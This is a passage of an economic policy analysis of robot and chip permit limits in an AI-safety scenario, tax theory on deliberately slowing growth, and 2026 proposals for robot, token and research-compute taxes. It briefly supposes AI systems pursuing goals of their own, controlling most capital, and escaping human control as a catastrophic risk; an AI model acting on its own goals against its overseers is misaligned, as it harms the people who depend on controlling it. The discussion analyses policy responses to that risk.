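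The total is harder to finance. Suppose the US economy produces $50 trillion in 2032, roughly what normal growth followed by the scenario's 50% jump would give. The $16 trillion companies pay for permits would equal about a third of that output, while building the robots would cost only $2.4 trillion at $30,000 each. The permit money doesn't use up steel or labour, because the government passes it on to citizens, who could lend much of it back to the companies. But if citizens spent most of it, companies would have trouble raising enough for the next auction, and the permit price would fall.

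McCluskey thinks a $200,000 permit price is lower than the scenario's assumptions imply, and a simple calculation supports him. If a robot works almost nonstop for four years and its work stays worth $30 an hour, that work is worth more than $1 million in total, so companies competing for permits should bid much more than $200,000.

But 80 million robots would drive that value down, because if each did the work of four people, together they would do the work of 320 million, nearly twice the American workforce. A buyer who pays $230,000 for a robot and its permit would break even over four years if the robot's work were worth about $6.60 an hour, before power and repairs. A price of $200,000 would make sense if companies expected robot work to become that cheap.

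The scenario's own figures for labour suggest that the $200,000 price may even be too high. If labour earns two thirds of a $50 trillion economy, the 20% of labour that AI and robots do in 2032 is worth about $6.7 trillion. Divided among 80 million robots, that is $83,000 each for the year, even if AI software did none of the work. A robot would then take almost three years to earn back its price and the price of its permit, and by then newer robots would probably have made it obsolete. The $200,000 price looks low only if the robots of 2032 are already much more useful than the 20% figure implies.

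### Whether the limit would give people time to adapt

The AI Futures Project's main reason for the limit is that very fast growth would be destabilising. Larsen expects that in the early 2030s AI will be able to operate robots at every step of making more robots, including mining, transport, and the production of motors, batteries and chips. He thinks the number of robots would then double every one to twelve months if governments did nothing. Doubling every month would multiply the number of robots by 4,096 in a year.

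A limit only matters if robots would otherwise multiply faster.

| Doubling time without a limit | Growth in a year | Effect of a fourfold limit | Effect of a twofold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | Slows growth enormously | Slows growth enormously |
| 6 months | Fourfold | None | Halves yearly growth |
| 12 months | Twofold | None | None |
| 2.2 years (Binder, with consumption) | 1.4-fold | None | None |

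If Binder's estimate for a whole economy also held for robots, permits and the dividend would be nearly worthless. Robot makers can grow faster than the economy only while they are a small part of it, so permits might well be expensive in 2032 and cheap a few years later. The dividend would then shrink just as people came to depend on it.

A limit may not protect many jobs even if it works. By Binder's very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power, 5 billion H100-equivalents could do the work of about 14 people for every American, so the chip limit would leave plenty of capacity to automate office work. In the scenario, most people stop working even with the limits in place. The robot limit might delay the loss of physical jobs, but the dividend does more than either limit to help people who lose their jobs.

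The permit scheme may also come too late, because McCluskey's median forecast for a large shock to employment without regulation is 2031, a year before the scheme starts. He admits that this disagreement with the scenario is odd, since he expects most other technologies to progress at the scenario's pace or a little slower. He thinks Americans will demand something like a robot limit before 2031 and that the Chinese government will face less pressure to match it, which would make an international deal harder. The limit might also become partisan in the US, with Democrats wanting a strict one to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth.

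### Rebuilding chip factories after a breakdown

The robot limit is also meant to make it harder for either country to rebuild its computing power if the deal collapses. Plan A relies on both countries destroying most of their new data centres. A country with billions of robots might quickly build new chip factories and fill new data centres with the chips.

At first, extra robots would make little difference to this, because the bottleneck would be chip-making machines. Dean thinks that even if China could buy the Dutch company's best machines, it would need about a year to learn to use them well and three or four years to match the West's output. The West has accumulated those machines over a decade, and their maker can't expand production quickly. Once robots could build the machines, the number of robots would matter a great deal.

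McCluskey similarly thinks the danger is small at the start of the deal and grows over time. He suggests leaving the robot limit out of the main agreement and adding it a year or two later, which he thinks the scenario's writers also expect. The limit might be redundant, because the plan already calls for bombing the robots or having them destroy themselves if the deal breaks down, but he wonders how reliable those provisions are.

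The case for limiting chips is stronger. Larsen estimates that with ten times as much compute, an intelligence explosion would run five to six times as fast. Using the lower figure, a later race would be about seven times as fast if compute quadrupled each year for two years, compared with 2.6 times if it doubled each year. The choice between a fourfold and a twofold limit matters only if the plan to destroy the data centres fails, but in that case it matters a lot.

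Dean also worries that researchers might find a way to make AI chips without today's complex machines, so that a secret project could make them underground. A limit on the number of robots and chips would not prevent this discovery. Inspectors in the special economic zones might notice the research, but only if it happened there.

### Dividing permits between countries

Larsen compares the negotiations over permits to those for the 1930 London Naval Treaty, in which the naval powers agreed how many tons of warships each could have. He expects the permit negotiations to be extremely tense, because the number of robots a country has would affect its power as its navy once did. The comparison isn't encouraging, because in 1936 Japan, which had accepted a smaller navy than Britain or the US, walked out of the talks on replacing the treaty. Plan A's limit would have to hold for eight years, from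 2032 to 2040.

McCluskey calls this the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious basis for the shares.

| Basis for the shares | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Population | China gets about four times as many permits as the US |
| Robots installed in recent years | China, with 59% of world installations in 2025, gets more than all other countries combined |
| Existing AI compute | The US gets five or six times as many as China, or about ten times by 2029, on Dean's estimates |

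Equal shares per person would shrink China's lead in robots, and McCluskey expects the US to object to shares based on how many robots each country already has. A bargain might give China more robot permits and the US more chip permits, so that each kept its current lead. Each country would then worry that the other had the more useful permits.

Letting countries sell each other permits would only partly ease the dispute. If American companies could buy Chinese permits, the initial shares would determine who gets the money but not where the robots go. Countries would still have reason to argue over the shares, since 10 million permits at $200,000 each are worth $2 trillion. And a government that wants the limit to preserve a military balance could hardly let its rival buy as many permits as it could afford.

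### What needs a permit

The permit scheme would also need a definition of a robot. The international standard describes an "actuated mechanism programmable in two or more axes with a degree of autonomy", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET adds that the IFR doesn't count drones, self-driving cars, cash machines or smart washing machines. If permits followed the IFR's definition, a driverless lorry wouldn't need one, although it replaces a driver just as a humanoid replaces a warehouse worker. Chinese and IFR statistics already seem to be based on different definitions.

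With $200,000 at stake per robot, companies would have a strong incentive to design machines that fall outside the definition. They would also build fewer, better robots. Suppose one robot costs $30,000 and another costs $100,000 but does twice as much work.

| | $30,000 robot | $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit of work, without permits | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost per unit of work, with a $200,000 permit | $230,000 | $150,000 |

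Permits would lead companies to buy better robots instead of cheaper ones, so the work robots do could grow much faster than their number. The chip limit largely avoids this problem because it counts computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip that is twice as fast uses twice as much of the allowance. A similar measure for robots would need an agreed way to compare a welding robot with one that carries boxes or looks after patients.

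McCluskey is unsure what to make of the geographical limits on robots. Zones suit factories and mines, but much physical work happens in homes, hospitals and streets. If robots had to stay inside the zones, people would keep that work, and employment would fall much less than it does in the scenario. If robots could leave, inspectors would have to track tens of millions of them across the country.

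### Extending the limit to consumer chips

The limit doesn't cover laptops, phones and games consoles at first. A government could try to train an AI by secretly connecting many of them, but this would take 5 to 10% of the world's computers, far too many to hide, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Economic growth would make such a project easier to hide. If consumer hardware increased tenfold, the same amount of computing power would be only 0.5 to 1% of the total, which is no more than about the share of AI chips that inspectors might miss. Plan A therefore suggests acting if production of consumer chips seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could require permits, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or combine the two by requiring permits only for chips that haven't been redesigned. Most people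 would then buy a redesigned laptop and wouldn't have to pay for a permit.

If consumer chip production grew as fast as the economy in the scenario, it would exceed twice its 2031 level during 2033, so chip makers would need the new designs soon after the robot limit began. The threshold also depends on progress in algorithms. Dean puts recent efficiency gains at very roughly tenfold a year, which would compound to 100,000-fold in five years. At that pace, existing laptops would become dangerous long before their number doubled, so a limit on consumer chips would help only if the agreement also kept algorithmic progress slow.

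## What tax theory says about slowing growth on purpose

Under Plan A, the government charges $200,000 for permission to build a $30,000 robot. Most economists who study taxation would instead leave machines untaxed and tax what people buy. Their advice depends on several conditions, and each of the main arguments for slowing growth on purpose assumes that one of them does not hold.

### Why economists advise against taxing machines

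In 1971, the economists Diamond and Mirrlees proved what is now called the production-efficiency result in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*. Production is efficient if firms can't make more of one good without making less of another. They showed that a government should keep production efficient even if its taxes distort people's choices and it wants to redistribute income. To do so, it should tax transactions between firms and households but not those between firms.

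Suppose the government had chosen the best possible taxes and production was still inefficient. Firms would have spare capacity. The government could make a small payment to every household, and firms could meet the extra demand. That would make households better off, so the taxes can't have been the best possible.

A tax on robots illustrates the cost of this inefficiency. Suppose a robot can pack a crate for $6, and a person would charge $10, the amount they could earn doing other useful work. A $5 tax on the robot's work raises its price to $11, so the firm hires the person. The customer pays $10, the government collects nothing, and the economy gives up $10 of other work to save $6 of machine time. If the government instead taxes each packed crate $4, whoever packs it, the customer still pays $10, but the robot does the packing and the government has $4 to spend.

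The loss compounds when machines build machines. In the earlier example, where the economy saves 35% of its output, loses 5% of its machines to wear each year and has m = 3, a 10% tax on the price of machines cuts growth from 100% to about 90% a year. After ten years, output is 39% lower than it would have been without the tax.

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht applies the argument to chips. Drug companies, weather forecasters and banks all use computation to produce other things, so taxing it raises the cost of everything they make.

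Diamond and Mirrlees's result can fail if any of its conditions does.

| Condition | How it could fail | What the government might do |
|---|---|---|
| Firms affect households only through prices | Accidents, pollution, loss of control over AI | Tax the harmful activity |
| The government can tax each kind of work at its own rate | Income tax depends on earnings, not occupation | Tax machines that replace low-paid workers |
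| Other taxes are already at their best levels | Wages are taxed more than machines | Close the gap |
| Other countries respond predictably | Each country races to outgrow the others | Agree on a joint tax or limit |
| Firms have no market power, and no profits go untaxed | A few companies dominate AI | Tax their excess profits |

### Taxes when people earn little from work

Diamond and Mirrlees had in mind an economy in which people earn wages. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, a Brookings Institution paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what changes as machines become able to do essentially all valuable work. In the first of two stages they describe, wages shrink, but people still own the machines and consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, AI systems control most capital and reinvest most of the output.

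In the first stage, taxes on wages stop raising enough money. If L is labour's share of output and e measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls, the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of output, is

L ÷ (1 + e × L)

With e at 0.5 and L, labour's share of output, at two thirds, a tax on wages could raise at most 50% of output. American governments now collect about 25% of output from all taxes. Once labour's share falls below about 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much. If labour's share were 10%, roughly what Plan A's figures for 2035 imply, the maximum would be 9.5% of output. Revenue could still rise in dollars if output grew fast enough, but it would be a small share of the economy.

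Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on consumption taxes, because these raise money without discouraging saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can invest it in a machine that doubles it in a year. With a 25% tax on consumption, they can buy $80 of goods now or $160 next year, so waiting still doubles what they can buy. If the government instead takes 25% of the machine's income, they can buy $100 of goods now or $175 next year, so waiting increases what they can buy by only 75%. The consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on the wealth people already hold. When wages disappear, it falls mostly on that wealth.

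In practice, evasion and people's ability to do untaxed work for themselves at home limit how high consumption taxes can go. If consumption taxes reach those limits and wealth is very unequal, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on capital income as a second-best option. They prefer to tax land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits, because such taxes don't discourage anyone from building machines.

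Fast growth would put another strain on consumption taxes. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a 37.5% rate could replace all American taxes while consumption is about two thirds of income. The rate would have to be at least 50% if the economy reinvested half of its output, and at least 125% if it reinvested 80%.

### The harvest from capital that AI owns

In the second stage, there may be too little human consumption to tax. AI systems might pursue goals of their own, or a few owners might consume all they want and reinvest the rest. Korinek and Lockwood model this as an AI that owns all the capital and a government that takes part of it each year for people to consume. They compare deciding how much to take to harvesting a growing tree.

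Let R be the factor by which the AI's capital K grows in a year, after the AI has spent what it wants on its own purposes. If capital doubles yearly, R is 2. The government takes a share t, so

people's consumption this year = t × R × K

capital next year = (1 − t) × R × K

A higher t gives people more now and less growth later. To find the best rate, Korinek and Lockwood measure people's satisfaction by the logarithm of their consumption, so an extra 1% is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. People also value next year's satisfaction at b times this year's, where b is about 0.96. Adding up the satisfaction of all future years gives a long sum in which t appears in only two terms:

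ln t ÷ (1 − b) + b × ln(1 − t) ÷ (1 − b)²

The first is the gain from taking a larger slice every year. The second is the loss from slower growth, which compounds. At the best rate, a slightly higher t adds as much to the first as it takes from the second:

1 ÷ t = b ÷ ((1 − b) × (1 − t))

This gives t = 1 − b, or about 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future. The formula doesn't include R, so the best tax rate is the same whether capital grows by 5% or 100% a year. The AI's own goals don't change the best rate either, because an AI that also has logarithmic preferences spends the same share of its capital whatever the tax.

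A 4% harvest would hardly slow an industrial explosion. If capital grows at a continuous rate of 0.69 a year, it doubles every 12 months. The harvest lowers the rate to 0.65, so doubling takes about 13 months. Halving the growth rate would take a continuous levy of about 35% a year, or 29% collected once a year. A government therefore needs a much smaller tax to share the gains than to slow growth.

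This contrast depends on the logarithm, though. Binder's formula for saving included a number η for how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and the logarithm corresponds to η = 1. Korinek and Lockwood consider higher values more realistic. In their example with η = 2, capital grows by 20% and the best harvest rises to 11%. The table extends their formula to faster growth.

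| Growth of AI capital before the harvest | Best harvest, η = 1 | Growth after it | Best harvest, η = 2 | Growth after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| 50% | 4% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 4% | 92% | 31% | 39% |

At η = 2, a harvest meant only to support people would more than halve the growth rate. People who expect to be hundreds of times richer in ten years have little reason to consume less today. With the larger harvest in the last row, they consume more for about the first six years and less after that.

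Either harvest slows growth only because people consume the proceeds. If they lent the money back to the factories, growth would continue almost as before.

### Harm to other people

Korinek and Lockwood leave out taxes that change behaviour to prevent harm, so their advice against taxing machines doesn't settle whether a government should slow growth for safety. The argument for slowing it relies on a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others. A company that pays this tax builds another robot only if the robot is worth more than its cost and the harm combined.

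In the earlier example, a tax that doubled the price of machines cut growth from 100% to 47.5% a year. A Pigouvian tax would double the price of a $30,000 robot only if each robot did $30,000 of expected harm. If companies built 60 million robots in a year, their total expected harm would have to be $1.8 trillion. If a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of $1,000 trillion, a bit under ten years of current world output, those robots would have to raise its probability by 0.18 percentage points. Many people worried about AI would find that plausible, but nobody can measure a change in risk that small.

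The tax also has to fall on whatever causes the harm. If the danger comes from AI systems that people can't control, it depends more on what those systems can do than on how many robots work in warehouses, so a tax on training more capable AI would fit better than a tax on all machines. If the harm comes from burning coal to power the factories, a carbon tax would fit better than either.

Delaying growth reduces the total risk only if fast growth is itself dangerous, or if people use the extra time to make machines safer. If each new factory carried the same risk no matter when someone built it, a tax would only postpone the danger.

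Albrecht points out that computation might also benefit people who don't pay for it. Chip makers may learn from one another's experience, and cheap computing allows inventions that its makers never profit from. In that case the right policy could be a subsidy instead of a tax. But he distrusts such arguments for taxes as well as subsidies, because harms and benefits are easy to assert and hard to measure.

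Any slowdown reduces output. If an economy that would have doubled every year doubles every two years instead, its output after ten years is 32 times its starting level rather than 1,024 times, a loss of 97%. But the slower economy reaches 32 times its starting size only five years late, and extra goods matter less to people who are already rich.

A rough calculation can weigh the slowdown against the risk of extinction. Suppose people have 40 years left to live, value a year of life at today's living standards at five times their yearly consumption, and have logarithmic preferences, and that consumption grows with output until it reaches 1,024 times today's level. The slowdown then lowers the value of those 40 years by about 6%, so they should accept it if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by at least 6 percentage points. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of extinction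 at 10% to 30%, so by their figures the slowdown would have to remove between a fifth and three fifths of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject the slowdown, unless they also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

### A tax or a limit

A government can slow growth with a tax, which fixes the price, or with permits, which fix the quantity. If the government knew exactly how investors would respond, the two could give the same result. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government doesn't know.

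Suppose a government believes that a machine can build three machines a year (m = 3) and wants growth of 47.5%. It could double the price of machines with a tax or issue permits that allow only that much growth. The table shows what happens if the government is wrong about m and the saving rate stays the same.

| True value of m | Growth without any policy | Growth with the tax | Permit price under the limit, compared with the machine's price |
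|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 47.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 205% | 100% | 300% |

The tax keeps the price predictable, but growth could be anywhere from 30% to 100% a year. Over five years, output would grow about 4-fold at 30% and 32-fold at 100%. The limit keeps growth predictable, but a permit might cost a third as much as a machine or three times as much.

Weitzman's rule compares how quickly the harm from one more machine rises as the number of machines grows with how quickly the loss from giving up one more machine rises as the limit gets tighter. A limit is better than a tax if the harm rises faster. The harm might rise quickly if, for example, inspectors can check only a certain number of new factories each year and miss dangerous ones beyond that number.

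A tax is better than a limit if every machine does about the same harm. If m is 6, the limit stops investors from buying machines for which they would pay four times the normal price. If the harm from each machine equals only its normal price, that wastes a lot of output. A government can also combine a limit with a tax by issuing a fixed number of permits and selling more at a set maximum price.

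The danger of losing control of AI might rise gradually, or it might jump at some level of ability that nobody can identify in advance. A jump would be a reason to use a limit, as Plan A does.

### Workers who need time

Economists who have calculated the best tax on robots have mostly aimed to protect workers, and the rates they find are low. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) models an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and make everyone else more productive. "Robots" here means any equipment or software with that effect.

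The government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. If it supports people with low incomes generously, some highly paid workers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between routine workers and others, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government support routine workers more generously.

Rebelo and colleagues find that the best tax is 5.1% of a robot's price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade and 0.6% in the one after that. It then falls to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before automation have retired and younger people have been free to choose other work. The plan requires later governments to keep to it, though each would gain by taxing robots again to help the routine workers of its own day.

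*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) uses measured effects of robots on American wages to estimate that the best tax on robots is 3.8% to 6.4%. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, the published version lowered this to between 1% and 3.7%. The paper also finds that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. When machines make up more of the economy, a tax on them distorts more production for the same effect on wages.

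A 5.1% tax would lengthen the doubling time in the earlier example from 12 months to only about 12.5. The models also describe an economy in which people can still move to other jobs. In the version of Rebelo and colleagues' model that pays everyone an equal rebate, the government should tax robots only while automation is partial. So these papers don't support a large tax on a fully automated economy.

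The economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi give a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on redistribution. Workers who lose their jobs take time to find new ones and often can't borrow in the meantime, and firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The argument holds only if the government can't easily replace the lost income.

A fast-growing economy could probably afford to replace the wages of workers who lose their jobs to machines. If machines replace half of all workers and labour earned two thirds of output, this would cost a third of the original output. After output has doubled every year for three years, that is only about 4% of output. Halving the growth rate over those three years would leave output 65% lower than it would otherwise have been.

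Money doesn't replace everything people get from a job. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research finding that governments should reward work for its own sake only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or political stability. Once payments could cover workers' wages, slowing growth on their behalf would need a similar justification.

### Tax codes that favour machines

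In many countries, a company that hires a person pays more tax than one that buys a machine to do the same job. Economic Forces cites Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson's example of an American company with 1,000 workers, which pays more tax in total than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Rebelo and colleagues estimate the effective American tax on robots at 1.8% after the 2017 tax reform. Korinek and Lockwood write that companies that borrow to buy equipment can end up with a subsidy, because they may deduct both the interest and accelerated depreciation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2020 that such differences lead American firms to automate too much.

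Suppose taxes add 25% to the cost of a worker and 5% to the cost of a machine. If the worker costs $60,000 a year before tax and the machine $70,000, the firm pays $75,000 for the worker and $73,500 for the machine. It buys the machine, although the worker would do the job with $10,000 less of the economy's resources. Taxing both equally would raise output, so this is the only one of the arguments in which a higher tax on machines has no overall economic cost. Governments could also equalize the taxes by cutting the one on wages, and Albrecht wants them to fix the imbalance before they create a new tax.

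The argument justifies only closing the tax gap between workers and robots, and it matters less as robots get cheaper. A $30,000 robot that runs nonstop for four years costs less than $1 an hour, not counting power and repairs, so firms would choose it over a $30-an-hour worker even if neither were taxed.

### Countries that fear each other's growth

Diamond and Mirrlees set aside what they called "game-theoretic" situations, in which each country's best choice depends on what the others will do. Rivalry over growth is one such situation. If industrial output brings military power, each country's new factories make the others less safe, and no government counts that harm when it decides how much to invest.

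Suppose two equal countries would each prefer to reinvest 30% of output, but each reinvests 60% because the other does. With m = 3 and 5% wear, both grow by 175% a year instead of 85%. Neither gains an advantage over the other, and each consumes 40% of its output today instead of 70%. A joint tax that brought both countries back to 30% would leave the balance of power unchanged.

The extra factories aren't entirely wasted, since both countries can consume more later. So the tax is worthwhile only if the race pushes investment well beyond what people would choose for their own sake, or makes war more likely. A country that acted alone would fall behind, as Binder warns. If it slowed its growth so that output doubled every two years, while an equal rival's output doubled every year, the rival's economy would be 32 times as large after ten years.

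Even without rivalry, one country's tax may only move growth elsewhere. Suppose a factory earns back its cost in 12 months at home and 15 months abroad, where power and transport are worse. If a tax doubles the price of the home factory, earning back its cost takes 24 months, so investors build abroad. The world then grows nearly as fast as before, and the country with the tax loses the factories and the revenue. Albrecht expects an American tax on compute to push the training of AI models to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity.

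How much it matters that a taxed industry moves abroad depends on the harm the tax is meant to prevent. If a country taxes factories because they pollute its rivers and the factories leave, the pollution leaves with them. But if the concern is AI that nobody can control, moving the data centres abroad doesn't make people at home any safer. It wouldn't protect their jobs either, because local firms would still compete with imports made by robots.

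Consumption taxes largely avoid the problem because they depend on where people buy. Diamond and Mirrlees advise a country that can't affect world prices to tax imported consumer goods at the same rate as domestic ones, so a factory's owner saves no tax by moving it abroad. But such a tax doesn't slow factories at home either.

A tax on machines is harder to escape if all buyers depend on the same supplier, such as the Dutch maker of chip equipment. A tax on that equipment would affect buyers everywhere, but the Dutch government would have to agree to it, and buyers would have a stronger reason to develop their own equipment.

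Even the 4% harvest assumes that the AI's capital cannot move abroad. Capital that moved to a country without the harvest would be about 50% larger after ten years than if it had stayed. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter article for Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood call international coordination "crucial" because AI services cross borders easily. They suggest that the countries leading in AI could push for common rules on taxing digital services. They also advise against taxing AI hardware for now, comparing it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though according to the article the company had no input into it.

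## Taxes on robots, compute and tokens proposed in 2026

Slowing growth on purpose requires a tax or limit that a government can enforce. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested taxes on automated labour. In August, Bill Gates published an essay calling for taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. Going Concern's *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax* reprints that part of the essay. *Position*, by the Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), describes how a government could collect a tax on tokens. Felipe Calero's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes limiting the compute that AI companies use for research.

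| Proposal | What it would tax or limit | When | Rate | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Robots and tokens, except for uses such as medicine and education | No date | None | Slow job losses a little, pay for retraining |
| OpenAI | Automated labour, profits, capital gains | No date | None | Replace lost taxes on wages |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to consumers | Possibly once AI profits are very large | 10% as an example | Protect government revenue, share gains between countries |
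| Calero | Research compute, and the use of powerful AI | If evidence of serious harm appears | None | Slow AI progress and job losses |

### Taxing robots like workers

Gates first suggested a robot tax in 2017. He argued that a person who does $50,000 worth of factory work pays tax on that income, so a robot that does the same work should face a similar tax (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). Delaney (2017) reported that Gates wanted to slow automation at least temporarily and pay for more work with elderly people and schoolchildren. In the 2026 essay, he adds that the tax system already favours machines over workers.

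For a rough estimate of how the 2017 rule would affect growth, suppose the worker pays $10,000 in tax, or 20%, and the government takes the same share of everything that machines produce. If owners save 35% of what is left and the government spends its share on consumption, saving falls from 35% to 28% of output. In the earlier example with m = 3 and 5% wear, growth falls from 100% to 79% a year, and the doubling time lengthens from 12 months to about 14. A tax on robots alone, or one with exemptions, would slow growth less.

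Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, said in 2017 that taxing robots risked being "protectionism against progress" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, warned that the tax would discourage investment and reduce hiring wherever robots make workers more productive. This objection weakens as robots need fewer people to work with them.

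Gates replies that his critics overlook the value of work to people and society, and that faster innovation will make "a little inefficiency" affordable. A 20% tax would cause more than a little inefficiency, since output after ten years would be about two thirds lower than without the tax. But output would still be more than 300 times its starting level, so the inefficiency would be affordable if growth is that fast.

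Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, because companies that become more productive expand and hire (Pringle, 2026, *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*). That has been true for much of the past, but it will continue only if growing companies still need people. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the issue, because a token tax would make the chips it sells less profitable to run.

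### Jobs that only people may do

Gates also proposes "Human Reserved" jobs, which governments would keep for people even if machines could do them. Some would stay human permanently, such as childcare or jury service. Governments would protect others temporarily to help people who can't easily change careers, such as older factory workers. He told Axios, in *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), that he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs at most, and only at first. GeekWire reports that he reached that figure by assuming shorter workdays and earlier retirement.

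This could limit growth much more than his tax. Suppose people keep 40% of tasks permanently, everyone moves into them, and machines do the rest for free. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output can rise to only about 6 times its starting level. If it is 0.3, output can rise to only 3.7 times its starting level.

Gates would let people in some protected professions use AI, and if that made them five times as productive, both ceilings would rise fivefold. Physical output could also keep doubling while GDP levelled off, because building robots doesn't require childminders or juries. Reserving jobs in mines and factories would slow that doubling, but Gates suggests only temporary protection for manufacturing workers.

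Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, doubts that there are enough people for the jobs Gates most wants to protect. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, Etzioni notes that American home care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year and that there will be about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. If this work were reserved for people, he argues, the families who could pay the most would get the care. Higher pay would attract more workers, especially if machines had taken their old jobs, but someone would have to fund it.

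### OpenAI's taxes and wealth fund

OpenAI's main concern is government revenue. It expects AI to raise profits and capital gains while shrinking the wages that pay for social security and health care, according to PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*. Its suggestions include higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, and "taxes related to automated labor" (Fortune, 2026). It also proposes incentives for companies that keep and retrain workers. A public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, would share the gains with citizens (The Next Web, 2026).

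The fund's effect on growth would depend on how it used its income. Suppose it owned a tenth of all machines in the earlier example. If it reinvested 35% of its income, as other owners do, growth would stay at 100% a year. If it paid all its income to citizens and they spent it, growth would fall to about 90%, and output would double in 13 months instead of 12.

Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, praises the deregulatory ideas in OpenAI's paper but objects to its central planning and redistribution. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so there is no detailed plan to test. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses.

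### Collecting a tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on what AI companies charge for tokens. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills $1 would pay the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies or data centres would also collect it. AI companies below a certain revenue would be exempt.

Business customers would be exempt too, in line with Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax consumption and not production, so the tax would do little to slow automation. It would apply to someone using a chatbot at home but not to a company that replaced its call centre with AI. Economic Forces points out that this exemption makes the token tax an ordinary sales tax on AI services. It therefore leaves in place companies' incentive to choose AI over workers, which Irwin and colleagues give as one reason to tax automation.

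Cloud companies, which often run the models in their data centres, would check the token counts. They would first compare what the AI company reported with their own logs. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that only the audits would work today, because the other two methods have unsolved technical problems. AI companies would resist audits to protect their trade secrets.

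An AI company could avoid some of the tax by reporting fewer tokens for the same text or by secretly switching to a cheaper model. It could also leave out the hidden tokens a model generates while working out an answer. Some of this would matter less if the tax were a percentage of the bill, as in the 10% example, because tax officials could check what customers paid. Free services and flat subscriptions would still be hard to tax.

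A customer could also escape the tax by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such users. But a company running a model for its own business would probably be exempt, so the register would matter mainly if governments dropped the business exemption.

### What a token tax measures

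Etzioni would accept Gates's robot tax but not his token tax, because tokens measure effort rather than lost jobs. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens all the time, while a system that replaces a 40-person call centre might use few. The tax would then fall more heavily on the tutoring, which Gates wants to spare.

He also points out that prices fall quickly. AI as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. At that rate, the price falls enough to offset a 10% tax in about 12 days. The tax would have raised $2 per million tokens at the 2022 price and less than a cent at the 2024 price, so use would have had to grow about 280-fold to keep revenue the same.

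A government could instead tax the calculations a chip performs. Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens because, under a tax on calculations, an AI company that halved the calculations behind an answer would halve its tax, even though the answer would replace just as much human work. But a tax set as a percentage of the token price would also fall whenever the company passed its savings on to customers. Only a fixed charge per token would avoid this.

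Economic Forces quotes Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, calling a tax on compute a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Economic Forces objects that lawmakers would struggle to distinguish AI from video games or a phone's autocorrect, and cites Korinek's view that the tax would raise little money. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues against rewriting the tax code now for a future economy with little human labour, because nobody knows enough about that economy. This uncertainty is a good argument against a permanent tax today, but a weaker one against preparing a tax that would start only if the evidence changes.

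*Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* raises an objection that applies to all such narrow taxes. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, the profits might go to companies with valuable data, and a tax on tokens would miss those profits.

### Why limiting research compute slows AI and not factories

Robots make goods, and AI models do some of the work of the businesses that use them, so taxing either one mainly reduces output. It slows AI progress only indirectly, by leaving AI companies less money for research. Limiting research compute slows AI progress directly, because companies use it to test ideas and train new models, but existing models keep working. Output might even rise for a while, because companies could rent their spare chips to customers.

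Calero would restrict each large AI company in three ways:

- a yearly cap on all the compute it uses for research;
- a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, starting high enough to spare small companies;
- a cap on each training run, so that the company can't put its whole allowance into one giant model.

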